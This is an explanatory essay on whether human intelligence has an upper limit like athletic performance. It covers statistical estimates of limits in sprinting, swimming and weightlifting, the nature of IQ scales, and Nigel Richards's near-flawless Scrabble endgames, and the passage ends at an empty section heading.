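# Does human intelligence have an upper limit, as athletic performance does?

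## What a limit on intelligence would mean

An upper limit on human intelligence would be a level of intellectual performance that no person could exceed. The usual comparison is with sport. In the men's 100 metres, Jim Hines ran 9.95 seconds in 1968, Carl Lewis 9.92 in 1988, Maurice Greene 9.79 in 1999 and Usain Bolt 9.58 in 2009. The record has not improved since. According to Men's Fitness Online's *100m world record* (2026), nobody except Bolt has run faster than 9.69, and the best time of 2026 was 9.79, the same as Greene's in 1999. Florence Griffith Joyner set the women's record, which World Athletics gives as 10.49, in 1988. Sprinters seem to be approaching a minimum time set by the human body. The question is whether the best mathematicians, scientists and chess players are close to a similar limit.

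### Five meanings of a limit

People use the word "limit" for several different things, and an argument that holds for one of them can fail for another.

| Term | Meaning | In the men's 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Actual maximum | The best performance anyone has recorded so far | 9.58 seconds |
| Likely maximum | The best performance one should expect from a given number of people under given conditions | Depends on how many people run and how they train |
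| Possible maximum | The best performance any human could reach under stated conditions of training, equipment and biology | Unknown; one model from 2008 puts it at 9.48 seconds |
| Task ceiling | The best result a task allows anyone, human or machine | Zero seconds, since the clock cannot go lower |
| Limit for any system | The highest ability that physics, mathematics and available information allow any mind or machine | Light covers the distance in about a third of a microsecond |

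The highest level actually reached can be well below the highest level possible. A team under Alan Wilson of the Royal Veterinary College in London put tracking collars on five wild cheetahs in Botswana and logged 367 runs. The fastest reached 25.9 metres per second, according to Scientific American's *Speed Test Devised for Wild Cheetahs*, while captive cheetahs chasing a lure in a straight line have reached 29. Someone who knew only about the five wild animals could not have known that the species can run at least 12 per cent faster.

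The possible maximum also depends on the conditions assumed. Mark Denny, a biologist at Stanford, modelled the figure of 9.48 seconds from a century of race results. Research by Puma, Bolt's sponsor, suggests that Bolt might have run 9.42 in today's carbon-plated spikes. Puma sells spikes, so its estimate deserves some suspicion, but new shoes could plainly carry a runner past a limit calculated for the old ones. Schooling, books, notation and computers play the same role in intellectual performance.

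Task ceilings matter more for thinking than for running. A test of forty questions cannot show which of two people is more able if both answer all forty correctly. In checkers, which computer scientists solved in 2007, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no amount of extra ability will win against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

### The sprinter, the cheetah and the car

The limit on human running speed comes from human legs, and other animals and machines can move much faster. Guinness World Records' *Fastest 100 m by a land mammal* lists a cheetah that ran 100 metres from a standing start in 5.95 seconds in 2012. An ordinary car on a motorway can hold a speed that a cheetah reaches only in a short burst. Neither fact bears on how fast a person could run, because a cheetah has a different body and a car moves on wheels.

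Legged robots have recently outrun the fastest human sprinters too. A humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds in Beijing on 22 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Four days later the robot Tiangong Ultra ran it in 8.64 seconds, though Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the conditions were robot-specific. The same model took 21.50 seconds in 2025. It still could not stop after the finish, and BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) describes it crashing into a padded wall.

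The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Even if the best living mathematicians had reached the human maximum, a differently built mind might still go much further. And a machine that outdid every mathematician would not show whether people could still improve.

Some writers argue that any mind would have a limit. The philosopher Colin McGinn (2025), in *Limits of Intelligence*, proposes that intelligence has a maximum, which he compares to the speed of light. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, notes that chess programs overtook people quickly, but that their progress slowed somewhere above 3,500 on the Elo scale, a rating of playing strength on which world champions stand near 2,800. He expects machines in general to reach a limit at some multiple of the human one. Chess is a weak guide because the slowdown may come from the task ceiling: programs that rarely make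 a mistake have little left to gain. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, distinguishes how much more capable than humans AI could become from how easily anyone could get it there. Cars, for example, can go faster than any sprinter, but people took a very long time to build one.

### The best of a hundred, a million and eight billion

The likely maximum is the kind of limit we can calculate. Suppose a trait follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, and is measured in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread around an average. If we pick N people at random many times and record the highest value each time, the average of those values is the expected maximum for a group of N.

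On a bell curve, the share of people more than x SD above average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of N people should be near the point where that share is 1/N. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N and solving for x gives a rough estimate of √(2 ln N) SD above average for the best person, where ln is the natural logarithm.

This formula gives values that are too high. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge people to stop using it unless N is "fantastically large". They recommend finding the point on the curve with about 0.56/N of the population above it. For a million people, their method gives 4.87 SD and the rough formula gives 5.26, while the exact value is 4.86.

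| People picked at random | Expected best, in SD above average | Rough formula √(2 ln N) | Expected best as an IQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 138 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 5.3 | 173 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 6.8 | 196 |

The last column uses the convention that IQ has an average of 100 and an SD of 15. The expected best score rises very slowly as the group grows. The group has to grow from a hundred people to about two million to double the best person's lead over the average from 2.5 SD to 5. The essayist Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, finds a lead of 6.45 SD for ten billion people, so adding two billion people to the present eight billion would raise the expected best score by about half an IQ point. Yet a normal distribution has no endpoint, meaning no value beyond which the probability is zero. Someone who saw the best score rise so slowly as the group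 grew might well conclude, wrongly, that it was nearing a limit.

Records become rarer with time even when there is no limit. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) sets out the argument. In a long series of results that differ only by luck, each of the first hundred is equally likely to be the highest, so the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of being a new record, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, counting the first result as one: about five in a hundred attempts and about fourteen in a million. These numbers do not depend on the shape of the distribution. Traits with and without an endpoint therefore produce records at the same declining rate, and nobody can detect an endpoint from the rarity of records alone. Detecting one requires examining the sizes of the top results and how closely they cluster. Statisticians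 do this with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, and have used it to estimate endpoints for several sports.

In real sport, conditions usually change. Wergen also describes a model in which the average result improves by a fixed amount at every step, and records then fall at a steady rate for as long as the improvement lasts. A long gap between records may therefore mean that training, equipment or the number of competitors has stopped improving, and a new source of improvement can end it. *Men's world records* (Men's Fitness Online, 2026) gives two examples. The 50 metres freestyle record, set in the era of the now banned "super-suits", lasted 17 years, about as long as Bolt's has so far, until Cameron McEvoy swam 20.88 seconds in 2026. Much of that wait was due to the ban, because swimmers without the suits had to catch up with times set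 in them. In the marathon, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London the same year, and two others in that race also beat the old record of 2:00:35.

So a plateau in records does not by itself show that people have reached the possible maximum, and one exceptional person does not show that there is no maximum. Chance alone can put one person far ahead. In a group of eight billion on a normal curve, the best person leads the runner-up by about 0.15 SD on average, but roughly one time in twenty the gap is more than three times that. A trait with a hard limit can also produce a lone leader. Bolt is 0.11 seconds ahead of everyone else in history, which is consistent with a fastest possible time of 9.48 seconds. Similarly, Nigel Richards has dominated Scrabble as Bolt did sprinting, but this does not show that Scrabble skill has no limit. An exceptional person does show that the possible maximum is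 at least as high as the best anyone has done.

All of this assumes a random group, which competitors are not. Most people never train as sprinters, and most have never had the schooling to find out whether they could do research mathematics. If only a million people chosen at random got the chance, the expected best among them would be 4.9 SD above average, compared with 6.4 SD for everyone alive. Talented people seek out what they are good at, which narrows the gap by an amount that is hard to estimate.

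### Seconds, kilograms and IQ points

Athletic performance is measured in units such as seconds and kilograms, which are the same for every athlete and have a true zero and equal steps. A lift of 200 kilograms is therefore twice a lift of 100, and a statistician can fit a curve to a series of records and estimate where it flattens out.

IQ points, by contrast, show a person's position relative to other people. Test makers give the test to a large sample and convert the results into positions on a normal curve, so an IQ of 130 means that a person did better than about 98 per cent of the population. Because IQ does not measure an amount of anything, 140 is not twice 70. Elo ratings fall in between, because a gap of 200 points always means that the stronger player should score about 76 per cent, but the zero is arbitrary, so a rating of 2,800 is not twice a rating of 1,400.

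Since the test makers choose the bell shape, the scores cannot reveal whether the underlying ability has an endpoint. The figure of 196 for the best of eight billion people follows from the ranking alone. If everyone became much better at reasoning tomorrow and kept the same order, a freshly scaled test would put the top person at 196 again. An IQ of 300 would belong to about one person in 10^40, and only around 10^11 people have ever lived, so the number has nobody to rank its owner against. (Tests in practice run out of usable questions long before that.)

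Some questions about a limit make sense even without a unit of intelligence. To ask whether anyone could ever outdo every person who has lived so far, we only need a way to tell who did better. Asking how close the best people are to the limit also requires measuring distances, and rescaling IQ can change those distances while keeping people in the same order. Improving scores that level off on one scale may therefore rise steadily on another.

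Some mental tasks have natural units, such as milliseconds of reaction time, digits recalled or words known, so people's performance on them can be compared as ratios. These ratios differ from one activity to the next. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, puts the fastest runners at about twice the speed of mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times over a mile. It also cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, so their scores can't be compared as a ratio. Training and character presumably account for part of these gaps, as AI Impacts acknowledges. "Twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, because people haven't agreed which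 of these quantities should double.

### One skill and many

A workable definition of intelligence is performance across many cognitive tasks, such as learning, planning, proving theorems, weighing evidence, understanding other people, and playing games. AI Impacts takes roughly this view, but concedes that no general measure makes sense across all possible minds. IQ is one measure of such performance among humans, and a chess rating is a much narrower one.

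A single number can be a misleading measure of ability. Wilson's team found that cheetahs ran at moderate speeds in most hunts, with an average top speed of 14.9 metres per second, and depended heavily on acceleration and sharp turns. Timing a cheetah over 100 metres would miss most of what makes it a good hunter.

Gwern gives a further, statistical reason for caution about champions. The person who ranks first on one trait is rarely first on a related trait, and one person is less likely to rank first on both in a larger group. The tallest basketball player is not the best one, although height helps. Similarly, the best chess player is probably not the best mathematician, and the person who performs best across all cognitive tasks may hold no record in any of them. A list of the highest human achievements in chess, mathematics and memory therefore describes a combination that no single person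 has shown, and possibly one that no single brain could hold.

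## Record statistics in running, swimming and weightlifting

Statisticians estimate the limit of performance in a sport in two main ways. They either calculate where the distribution of a period's best results ends, or plot records against the year and extend the curve until it flattens. For the men's 100 metres, the first method has given 9.56 seconds and the second 8.28, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

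### From the top few per cent to an endpoint

The first approach is extreme value theory, which needs only the best results. An analyst collects thousands of race times, turns them into speeds so that higher is better, and keeps the top few per cent. The slowest speed kept is the threshold, u. Above a high threshold most kinds of data thin out in nearly the same way, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, and a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution describes how. It has two parameters. The scale, σ, is in the units of the sport and measures how widely the top results are spread. The shape, γ, has no units and controls how quickly they run out. The share of the top results that beat the threshold by more than an amount y is

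(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

If γ is negative, the bracket shrinks as y grows and reaches zero when y equals σ/|γ|. Larger values of y have zero probability, so the endpoint is u + σ/|γ|.

When γ is −0.20, roughly the value for male sprinters, σ/|γ| is 5σ. If the threshold is 36 km/h (10 seconds for 100 metres) and σ is 0.34 km/h, the endpoint is 36 + 5 × 0.34 = 37.7 km/h, or 9.55 seconds.

| Distance above the threshold | Share beyond it, γ = −0.20 | γ = 0 | γ = +0.20 |
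|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| 3σ | 1.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 5σ | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 10σ | 0 | 0.005% | 0.4% |

When γ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which gets very small but never reaches zero. When γ is positive, the share falls even more slowly. In both cases any result, however high, has some probability, so there is no endpoint. Negative, zero and positive γ give the three families of tail that Wergen describes, and the bell curve belongs to the γ = 0 family.

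A small error in the estimate of γ produces a large error in the estimated endpoint. Changing γ from −0.20 to −0.10 moves the endpoint from 5σ above the threshold to 10σ, and as γ approaches zero the endpoint goes to infinity. The best result also approaches the endpoint slowly. When γ is −0.20, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of results, so halving it takes 32 times as many results.

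### The 100 metres

John Einmahl, an econometrician at Tilburg University, has estimated the limit of the 100 metres three times. In 2008 he and Jan Magnus used one personal best each from 970 men and 578 women. The fastest man in their data had run 9.78 seconds, and they estimated the limit for men at 9.29. In 2011 Einmahl and Sander Smeets, using results up to June 2008, raised the estimate to 9.51. Usain Bolt ran 9.58 fourteen months after their data ended, which was a large improvement on the old record but still slower than their estimated limit.

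Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used far more data, with 25,244 times by 5,618 men and 11,654 times by 2,528 women, all from 1991 to 2023. They took up to five yearly bests from each athlete instead of a single personal best. A few people run a disproportionate share of the fastest times, and a formula that allows for this cut the variance of the estimate by about 35 per cent. They repeated the calculation with cutoffs from the top 3 to the top 7 per cent of results and took the median estimate.

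For men the estimated limit was 9.56 seconds, only 0.02 below Bolt's record. Einmahl and He regard this as a middle estimate that someone could well beat, and they give 9.49 as a cautious lower bound, at 95 per cent confidence. For women the estimate was 10.34 seconds and the lower bound 10.20. Griffith Joyner's record of 10.49 is older than their data, in which the fastest woman ran 10.54, but the estimate suggests that women could match her time and beat it by some margin. Part of that margin comes from having fewer women in the sample.

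### Swimming

Swimmers seem to have more room to improve. *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2019) analysed the 200 fastest swimmers in each of 34 events between 2001 and 2018. In most events the estimated limit was 93 to 95 per cent of the world-record time at the start of 2019. In the men's 100 metres breaststroke, for example, the estimated limit was 53.81 seconds, while Adam Peaty's record was 57.10.

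These limits depend on Spearing and colleagues' assumption that every event has the same γ. The women's 50 metres freestyle alone gave a γ of 0.000, which would mean no limit, while the pooled 6,800 swims gave −0.147, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.152 to −0.143. The assumption fits the data reasonably well, but it is a large part of why the interval is so narrow. To measure the uncertainty, they also simulated 250 sets of results from their model and refitted it to each. They discarded ten refits that gave impossible results, such as a limit slower than times people had already swum.

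The records set since 2019 are all consistent with the estimates. Peaty swam 56.88 later that year. Spearing and colleagues judged the men's 100 metres freestyle record to be the weakest of all, about 7 per cent from its limit, and it has since fallen from 46.91 to 46.40, some 15 per cent of the way to that limit. These results are only weak support for the estimates, because swimmers were very unlikely to pass such distant limits within seven years. With a γ of −0.147, halving the gap between the best swim and the limit would take about 110 times as many swims.

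### Weightlifting

Weightlifting records understate what lifters could do, because competitors have only three attempts at each lift and must declare the weight before each one. Someone who lifts 185 kilograms and then misses 190 is credited with 185, although they might have lifted 188. Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, therefore treats the most a person could lift on the day as an unknown and infers it from every attempt, made or missed, and from the weights the lifter chose. The data cover 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes between 2017 and 2026.

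The table gives the results for men weighing 110 kilograms and women weighing 86. Lifters raise the bar overhead in one movement in the snatch and in two in the clean and jerk.

| Lift | Heaviest since 2019 | Endpoint from all attempts | Endpoint from best lifts only | Probability that an endpoint exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, snatch | 200 kg | 206 kg | 212 kg | above 99.9% |
| Men, clean and jerk | 242 kg | 245 kg | 257 kg | above 99.9% |
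| Women, snatch | 127 kg | 143 kg | 150 kg | 96% |
| Women, clean and jerk | 161 kg | 187 kg | 180 kg | 94% |

The men are within 1 to 3 per cent of the estimated limit. The best-lifts column is higher for them because most of the heaviest results come from a successful last attempt, which often involves some luck, so a model fitted only to those results overestimates strength.

This result depends on two choices. The first is how to count champions who compete many times. When Leonelli used only the best lifts but counted a champion's thirty competitions as one person, the probability that a limit exists fell to 82 per cent for the men's snatch and 79 per cent for the clean and jerk. A few dozen champions are too few to show where the tail ends, and the original result returned only when the analysis included the extra information in the attempts.

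The second choice is how much a lifter's maximum varies from one attempt to the next. When this variation was estimated freely from the data, the best fit implied that lifters open 17 per cent below their maximum and that the men's snatch has no limit. Leonelli rejected that fit because experienced lifters who repeat a maximum lift on another day typically vary by only about 3 per cent, and fixed the variation near that figure. Changing it within the physiologically plausible range moves the estimated limits by at most 5 kilograms.

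Even then, a single lift can exceed the model's limit on strength. In 2017 a man weighing 94 kilograms lifted 233 kilograms in the clean and jerk, 5.2 more than the limit for that year and bodyweight. Leonelli attributes the excess to ordinary variation between attempts.

### Curves fitted to records

The second approach estimates limits from past records. Geoffroy Berthelot and colleagues fitted flattening curves to 3,263 world records set since 1896. They concluded in 2008 that records had reached 99 per cent of their asymptotes, the levels the curves approach, and that half of the records would be within 0.05 per cent of those levels by 2027.

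Mark Denny's 2008 study, the source of the 9.48 seconds for men, also applied similar curves to racing animals. Winning speeds in the classic American horse races had stopped rising by the 1970s, and greyhounds had levelled off at about the same time, although breeders kept selecting for speed. These plateaus are useful evidence because they are more likely to come from the body. Horse racing has changed less than human racing, since thoroughbreds had nothing like professional training or carbon-plated shoes. In *On the Records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) compared 171 series of records, from sprinting to supercomputers and giant pumpkins, and they also describe horse racing speeds as rising and then apparently levelling off. Of all the fields they studied, sports and games improved most slowly and technology fastest.

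A curve can predict results in the near future well even if we can learn little from it about the limit. Radicchi (2012) assumed in *Universality, limits and predictability of gold-medal performances at the Olympic Games* that each Olympic winner closes, on average, a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to an unknown limit, with random variation that follows a bell curve. Radicchi tried many possible limits and picked the one that made the variation look most like a bell curve. The forecast for the men's 100 metres in London in 2012 was 9.63 seconds, give or take 0.13, and Bolt won in 9.63.

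The same calculation gave a limit of 8.28 seconds. The limit rose to 8.80 seconds when Radicchi included silver and bronze medallists, and leaving out the Games before 1928 made it impossible to pick a best estimate. For women, the data could not exclude a limit of zero seconds. The men's marathon limit was 5,771 seconds (1:36:11), which would require an average speed of 26 km/h. Sawe averaged 21.2 km/h in his record run.

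One weakness of all these curves is that records do not arrive like random draws. Berdahl and colleagues point out that sprinters set or equalled the men's 100 metres record in every year from 2005 to 2009, and that the pole vaulter Sergey Bubka set 19 records in ten years. A vaulter chooses the height of the bar and can raise the record one centimetre at a time. Armand Duplantis added one centimetre when he cleared 6.31 metres in March 2026, according to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026). Such records reflect what athletes find worth attempting as well as what they can do.

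### How the estimates have held up

| Study | Basis | Limit for the men's 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2008 | Top personal bests | 9.29 s |
| Denny, 2008 | A century of race results | 9.48 s |
| Einmahl and Smeets, 2011 | Top personal bests | 9.51 s |
| Radicchi, 2012 | Olympic winners | 8.28 s |
| Einmahl and He, 2025 | Several times per athlete | 9.56 s |

Nobody has broken any of these limits, but the three extreme-value estimates changed by a total of 0.27 seconds, more than the record improved between 1988 and 2008. The estimates also share an author and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

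The marathon estimate was much less accurate. Einmahl and Magnus gave 2:04:06 as the limit for men. Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in September 2008, the year their paper came out, and Sawe's 1:59:30 is more than four and a half minutes faster than their limit.

A curve fitted to marathon records up to 2003 could also have been misleading. According to the milestones in Men's Fitness Online's *Marathon world record* (2026), the record fell by eleven minutes between 1952 and 1967, or about 44 seconds a year. From 1967 to 2003 it fell by less than five minutes, or 8 seconds a year, which looks very much like the approach to a limit. Since 2003 it has fallen by 14 seconds a year.

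Other events show no common pattern. Some records were set before the athletes now trying to break them were born, while other long-standing records were broken in 2026. The table combines the list that Men's Fitness Online checked in November 2026 with the records in a second announcement, World Athletics' *Ratified*, from September.

| Men's event | Record | Year | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
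| 100 m | 9.58 s | 2009 | 9.69 s (2008) |
| 400 m | 43.03 s | 2016 | 43.18 s (1999) |
| 1,000 m | 2:11.83 | 2026 | 2:11.96 (1999) |
| 110 m hurdles | 12.75 s | 2026 | 12.80 s (2012) |
| Marathon | 1:59:30 | 2026 | 2:00:35 (2023) |
| Long jump | 8.95 m | 1991 | 8.90 m (1968) |
| High jump | 2.45 m | 1993 | 2.44 m (1989) |
| 50 m freestyle | 20.88 s | 2026 | 20.91 s (2009) |

The half marathon record fell too, to 57:20 in March, and Yomif Kejelcha ran 56:51 in August. Four records in the table date from 2026. The marathon improved by 0.9 per cent, the hurdles by 0.4, and the other two by 0.1 each. All four improvements are larger than the 0.05 per cent that Berthelot and colleagues thought would remain in half of all events by 2027. Four events are too few to refute a claim about half of all records, but they show that a record can still improve after standing for 14 or even 27 years.

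### Shoes, suits, drugs and new competitors

Equipment is the most obvious reason for a limit to move. NDTV Sports' *Sebastian Sawe's 1:59:30 Masterclass* (2026) reports that both men who ran under two hours in London wore a new Adidas shoe weighing less than 100 grams. Eliud Kipchoge had run 1:59:40 in Vienna in 2019, but his time did not count as a record because he had 41 pacemakers taking turns and a car projecting a laser line on the road. Seven years later Sawe ran ten seconds faster in an open race. It is hard to say how much the shoe contributed, since training and race nutrition may also have improved.

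Puma's researchers projected that Bolt would have run the sprint in 9.42 seconds in modern spikes, which is faster than even the cautious bound of 9.49. Bolt told reporters that he fully agreed, according to Sky Sports' *Usain Bolt*. But sprinters have had such spikes for several years, and none has run faster than 9.75 in those years. Either the spikes help less than Puma's researchers think, or nobody since has been as fast as Bolt.

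Swimming offers a cleaner test of equipment's effect because full-body suits spread in 2008 and the governing body banned them from the start of 2010. Spearing and colleagues cite tests in which the suits cut drag by up to 35 per cent. In their data, the number of very fast swims jumped in 2008 and 2009 and then fell.

Drugs have also shifted the records, by an uncertain amount. Ben Johnson ran the 100 metres in 9.79 seconds in 1988 while using a steroid, and lost the record when he failed the drug test. The official record took eleven years to reach the same time. In weightlifting, laboratories retested stored samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics and found 61 violations, 34 of them by medallists. The heaviest lifts by women weighing about 86 kilograms date from 2009 and 2012, and nobody has come near them since. When Leonelli included results back to 1998, the estimated limits for women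 rose from 143 to 157 kilograms in the snatch and from 187 to 196 in the clean and jerk. Any estimate of the limit for drug-free lifters therefore depends on which years the analyst includes.

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, allowed performance-enhancing drugs and offered up to a million dollars for beating a world record. Only one competitor did so. Kristian Gkolomeev, wearing one of the banned suits, swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 under the official record (The 42, *Only one word record 'broken' at divisive Enhanced Games event*). Fred Kerley, who said he had taken nothing, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97, which would have placed him eighth at the Paris Olympics (Mata, 2026, *Full results from Enhanced Games 2026 and world record comparisons*). The event attracted few of the world's best athletes, and several competitors came out of retirement for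 it, so the results reveal little about what drugs could do for someone like Bolt. They do suggest that the effect of drugs is too small to carry a merely very good athlete past the record.

New competitors have so far increased the number of fast sprinters more than they have improved the best times. By early August 2026, 48 men had run under 10 seconds that season, the most in any year, according to EssentiallySports' *Noah Lyles Leads Historic Track and Field Season Fighting Against Haters* (2026). The ten fastest included men from Cameroon, Nigeria, Colombia and Australia, yet the best time was 9.79. A thin tail produces this pattern because, with γ at −0.20, doubling the number of fast runners closes only 13 per cent of the gap between the year's best time and the limit. If the limit is 9.56, a best time of 9.79 would improve by about 0.03 seconds.

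### Tennis, where there is no clock

Tennis is closer to chess and Scrabble than to running, swimming or weightlifting, because its players can only be compared through the opponents they faced. Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal won 66 of the 81 Grand Slam titles between 2003 and 2023. In *How exceptional was the Big Three era?*, Leonelli (2026) estimated players' strengths from 197,926 men's matches since 1968 and used extreme value methods to study how far the best players stood above their contemporaries.

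Only Djokovic's peak was clearly higher than those of earlier champions. Federer's and Nadal's peaks were indistinguishable from those of Björn Borg, John McEnroe and Ivan Lendl. The recent period was exceptional because three such players stayed at the top together for so long. This kind of analysis cannot establish a limit on tennis ability, because a champion's lead can grow when the champion improves or when the rest get worse.

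### A limit for present conditions

Einmahl and He state that their figure applies to current conditions. They define the ultimate record as the fastest time within reach of any of the top athletes they study, and contrast what someone could run "tomorrow" with what people might run in the distant future. Leonelli's weightlifting limits also depend on the year, because the model includes a time trend that raises them by about a third of a kilogram a year for men and 0.6 to 0.8 kilograms for women.

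Spearing and colleagues come closest to claiming a permanent limit. In their model, better training and faster suits produce more fast swims each year but do not change the fastest possible time. This matched their data well enough, but it is physically doubtful, because a suit that reduces drag should help the fastest possible swimmer too.

These studies therefore estimate a possible maximum only for today's training, equipment and rules, and only if future competitors resemble present ones. The estimate for the men's 100 metres deserves the most confidence, because the data are plentiful and the record has stood despite new shoes and a much deeper field. Even so, the best guess and the cautious bound differ by a few hundredths of a second. The same method can fail badly when conditions change, as it did for the marathon.

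Applying this method to intelligence would be harder still, since IQ has no fixed unit and test makers choose its bell-shaped distribution. A bell curve has no endpoint, but a generalised Pareto distribution matched to the average and spread of its top 5 per cent does have one, 5.2 SD above the population average, or an IQ of 178, with a γ of about −0.13. On the bell curve, about 700 of the world's eight billion people should be above that supposed limit. The error shrinks as the threshold rises, so it should be much smaller for world-class athletes, who are far out in the tail of the human population. For a trait measured in a broad sample of people, though, a negative γ could easily come from the bell curve alone.

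## The playing record of Nigel Richards

Scrabble allows a more exact measurement of skill than an IQ test does, because in the last few moves of a game a computer can work out the best possible play and count how often a player misses it. Nigel Richards, a New Zealander born in 1967, has won more major Scrabble titles than any other player and has become world champion in two languages he does not speak.

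### How tournament Scrabble works

In Scrabble, two players take turns placing lettered tiles on a 15-by-15 board to form crossing words. Each holds up to seven tiles, drawn blind from a bag of 100. A play that uses all seven, called a bingo, earns 50 extra points. Most bingos are seven letters long, or eight when they include a letter already on the board.

In Scrabble, players can use any word on the official list without knowing what it means. The international list has more than 280,000 words, according to Defector's *From TED To PERNOCTATED, Scrabble's Best Player Knows No Limits*, a profile of Richards by Stefan Fatsis, a journalist who plays in tournaments. The best players learn the seven-letter words, of which there are about 34,000, and the 42,000 eight-letter words. Few learn many longer words, because they seldom fit on the board. According to The Justice's *Adam Logan crowned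 Scrabble champ* (2025), when both players know the same words, the advantage comes from scoring strategy.

For most of a game, neither player knows the other's tiles, so both must weigh probabilities to choose well. But players keep track of the tiles that have appeared, and once the bag is empty, each can work out what the other holds. From then on, a computer can find the best play by trying every continuation. O'Connor points out in a book on the game that even with one tile left in the bag, there are only eight cases to check, because that tile must be one of the player's eight unseen tiles.

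### Titles and defeats

Richards took up Scrabble at 28. His mother suggested it because she was tired of losing to him at cards, according to the Fédération Française de Scrabble's *Scrabblerama* (2025). He won the New Zealand championship at his first attempt in 1997, the English-language world championship in 2007, 2011, 2013, 2018 and 2019, and the North American championship five times.

By early 2024 Richards had won 76 per cent of more than 4,000 games rated by the world players' association. David Eldar of Australia, who has won two world titles, had won 68 per cent, and the rest of the top five had won 66 or 67 per cent. Richards outscored his opponents by an average of 72 points a game and Eldar by 49. Luck in drawing tiles limits how often even the best player can win, so a lead of eight percentage points is larger than it may seem. If the two men had faced similar opponents, these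 percentages would imply that Richards beats Eldar in about six games out of ten.

In July 2015 Richards won the French-language world championship, taking the final by two games to one. WESPA's *Nigel Wins Francophone World Championships* (2015) states that he had memorised an entire French Scrabble dictionary in nine weeks. The Fédération Française de Scrabble also gives nine weeks, but suggests that he learned words only up to nine or perhaps ten letters. The French list has 386,000 words, so he would have had to learn more than 6,000 a day to memorise all of it in that time. He evidently also knew which words were not on the list, because he successfully challenged opponents' invalid words, according to WGBH's *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French* (2015). He won the title again in 2018.

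He spent longer on Spanish, studying for about a year before he won the 2024 world championship in Granada, where he lost one game out of 24, as ABC News' *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world* reports. The defending champion, Benjamín Olaizola of Argentina, came second with 18 wins.

Richards sometimes loses. In November 2025 he lost the English-language world final in Accra by four games to two to Adam Logan, a mathematician. Eldar won the Causeway Challenge in Bangkok, which ended on 1 June 2026 and drew some 450 players. The organisers' reports (2026) show that Richards played. Eldar said afterwards that he was "not the best player in the room", according to The Straits Times' *Word nerds spend a weekend chasing Thailand’s Scrabble crown*. Someone who wins six games in ten against a rival will lose a best-of-seven match about three times in ten, so these defeats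 are weak evidence of any decline.

### Counting mistakes in the endgame

In 2020 Francis Desjardins, a former French-language world champion, and the programmer Gilles Blanchette built a program to solve Scrabble endgames. They gathered 588 of Richards's games from online sources and checked every move he made after the bag was empty. They also checked his opponents' moves in 298 games, limited to opponents who had at some time ranked in the top ten in North America or the world. They then gave the positions Richards had faced to Quackle, a program many players use for analysis.

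| | Richards | Top-ten opponents | Quackle, in Richards's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame moves | 919 | 432 | 919 |
| Errors | 11 | 202 | About 44 |
| Error rate | 1.2% | 47% | About 5% |
| Points lost | 31 | 1,818 | About 220 |
| Points lost per move | 0.03 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

The figures come from Defector, which reports that Quackle made four times as many errors as Richards and lost seven times as many points. Quackle was itself much more accurate than the top-ten players. Richards made 11 errors, few enough for luck to affect the count, but his underlying error rate is very likely between 0.6 and 2.1 per cent.

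The choice of games probably favours Richards. People are more likely to post a brilliant win than a dull one, and all the opponents' moves come from games against him, which they were often losing. Someone 150 points behind has little reason to search for an ending that loses by only 140. Nerves may also have affected the opponents' play. Language Log's *God of Scrabble* reprints remarks by Eric Salvador Tchouyo, a world champion from Cameroon, who says that even the biggest champions lose their nerve against Richards. Some of the opponents may also have been past their best. The same players' endgames against one another would make a fairer comparison.

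These problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if facing Richards doubled his opponents' errors, their usual rate would be about 23 per cent, still some twenty times his. Richards was also precise in games he was winning easily, when he had little reason to be.

Other experts once thought the endgame was the weakest part of Richards's play, so either he improved greatly or they misjudged him. Fatsis wrote in an outtake from his 2001 book *Word Freak*, quoted in *Nigel Richards, Scrabble's Bobby Fischer*, that leading players considered Richards's endgame poor, and that some blamed his reluctance to study board positions.

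Nobody has counted his errors earlier in the game as reliably, where the best play depends on hidden tiles and the opponent's response. Joshua Sokol, a North American champion, annotated one of Richards's games on Cross-Tables and questioned a low-scoring move that prepared a larger score for the next turn. Richards makes such moves so often that Sokol can usually see what he is planning. Sokol also told Defector that Richards seems to ignore clues such as how long an opponent takes to move, and would probably win more often if he sometimes bluffed with plausible invalid words. If Sokol is right, even Richards has not reached the highest possible level in the full game.

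### Perfect scores in duplicate Scrabble

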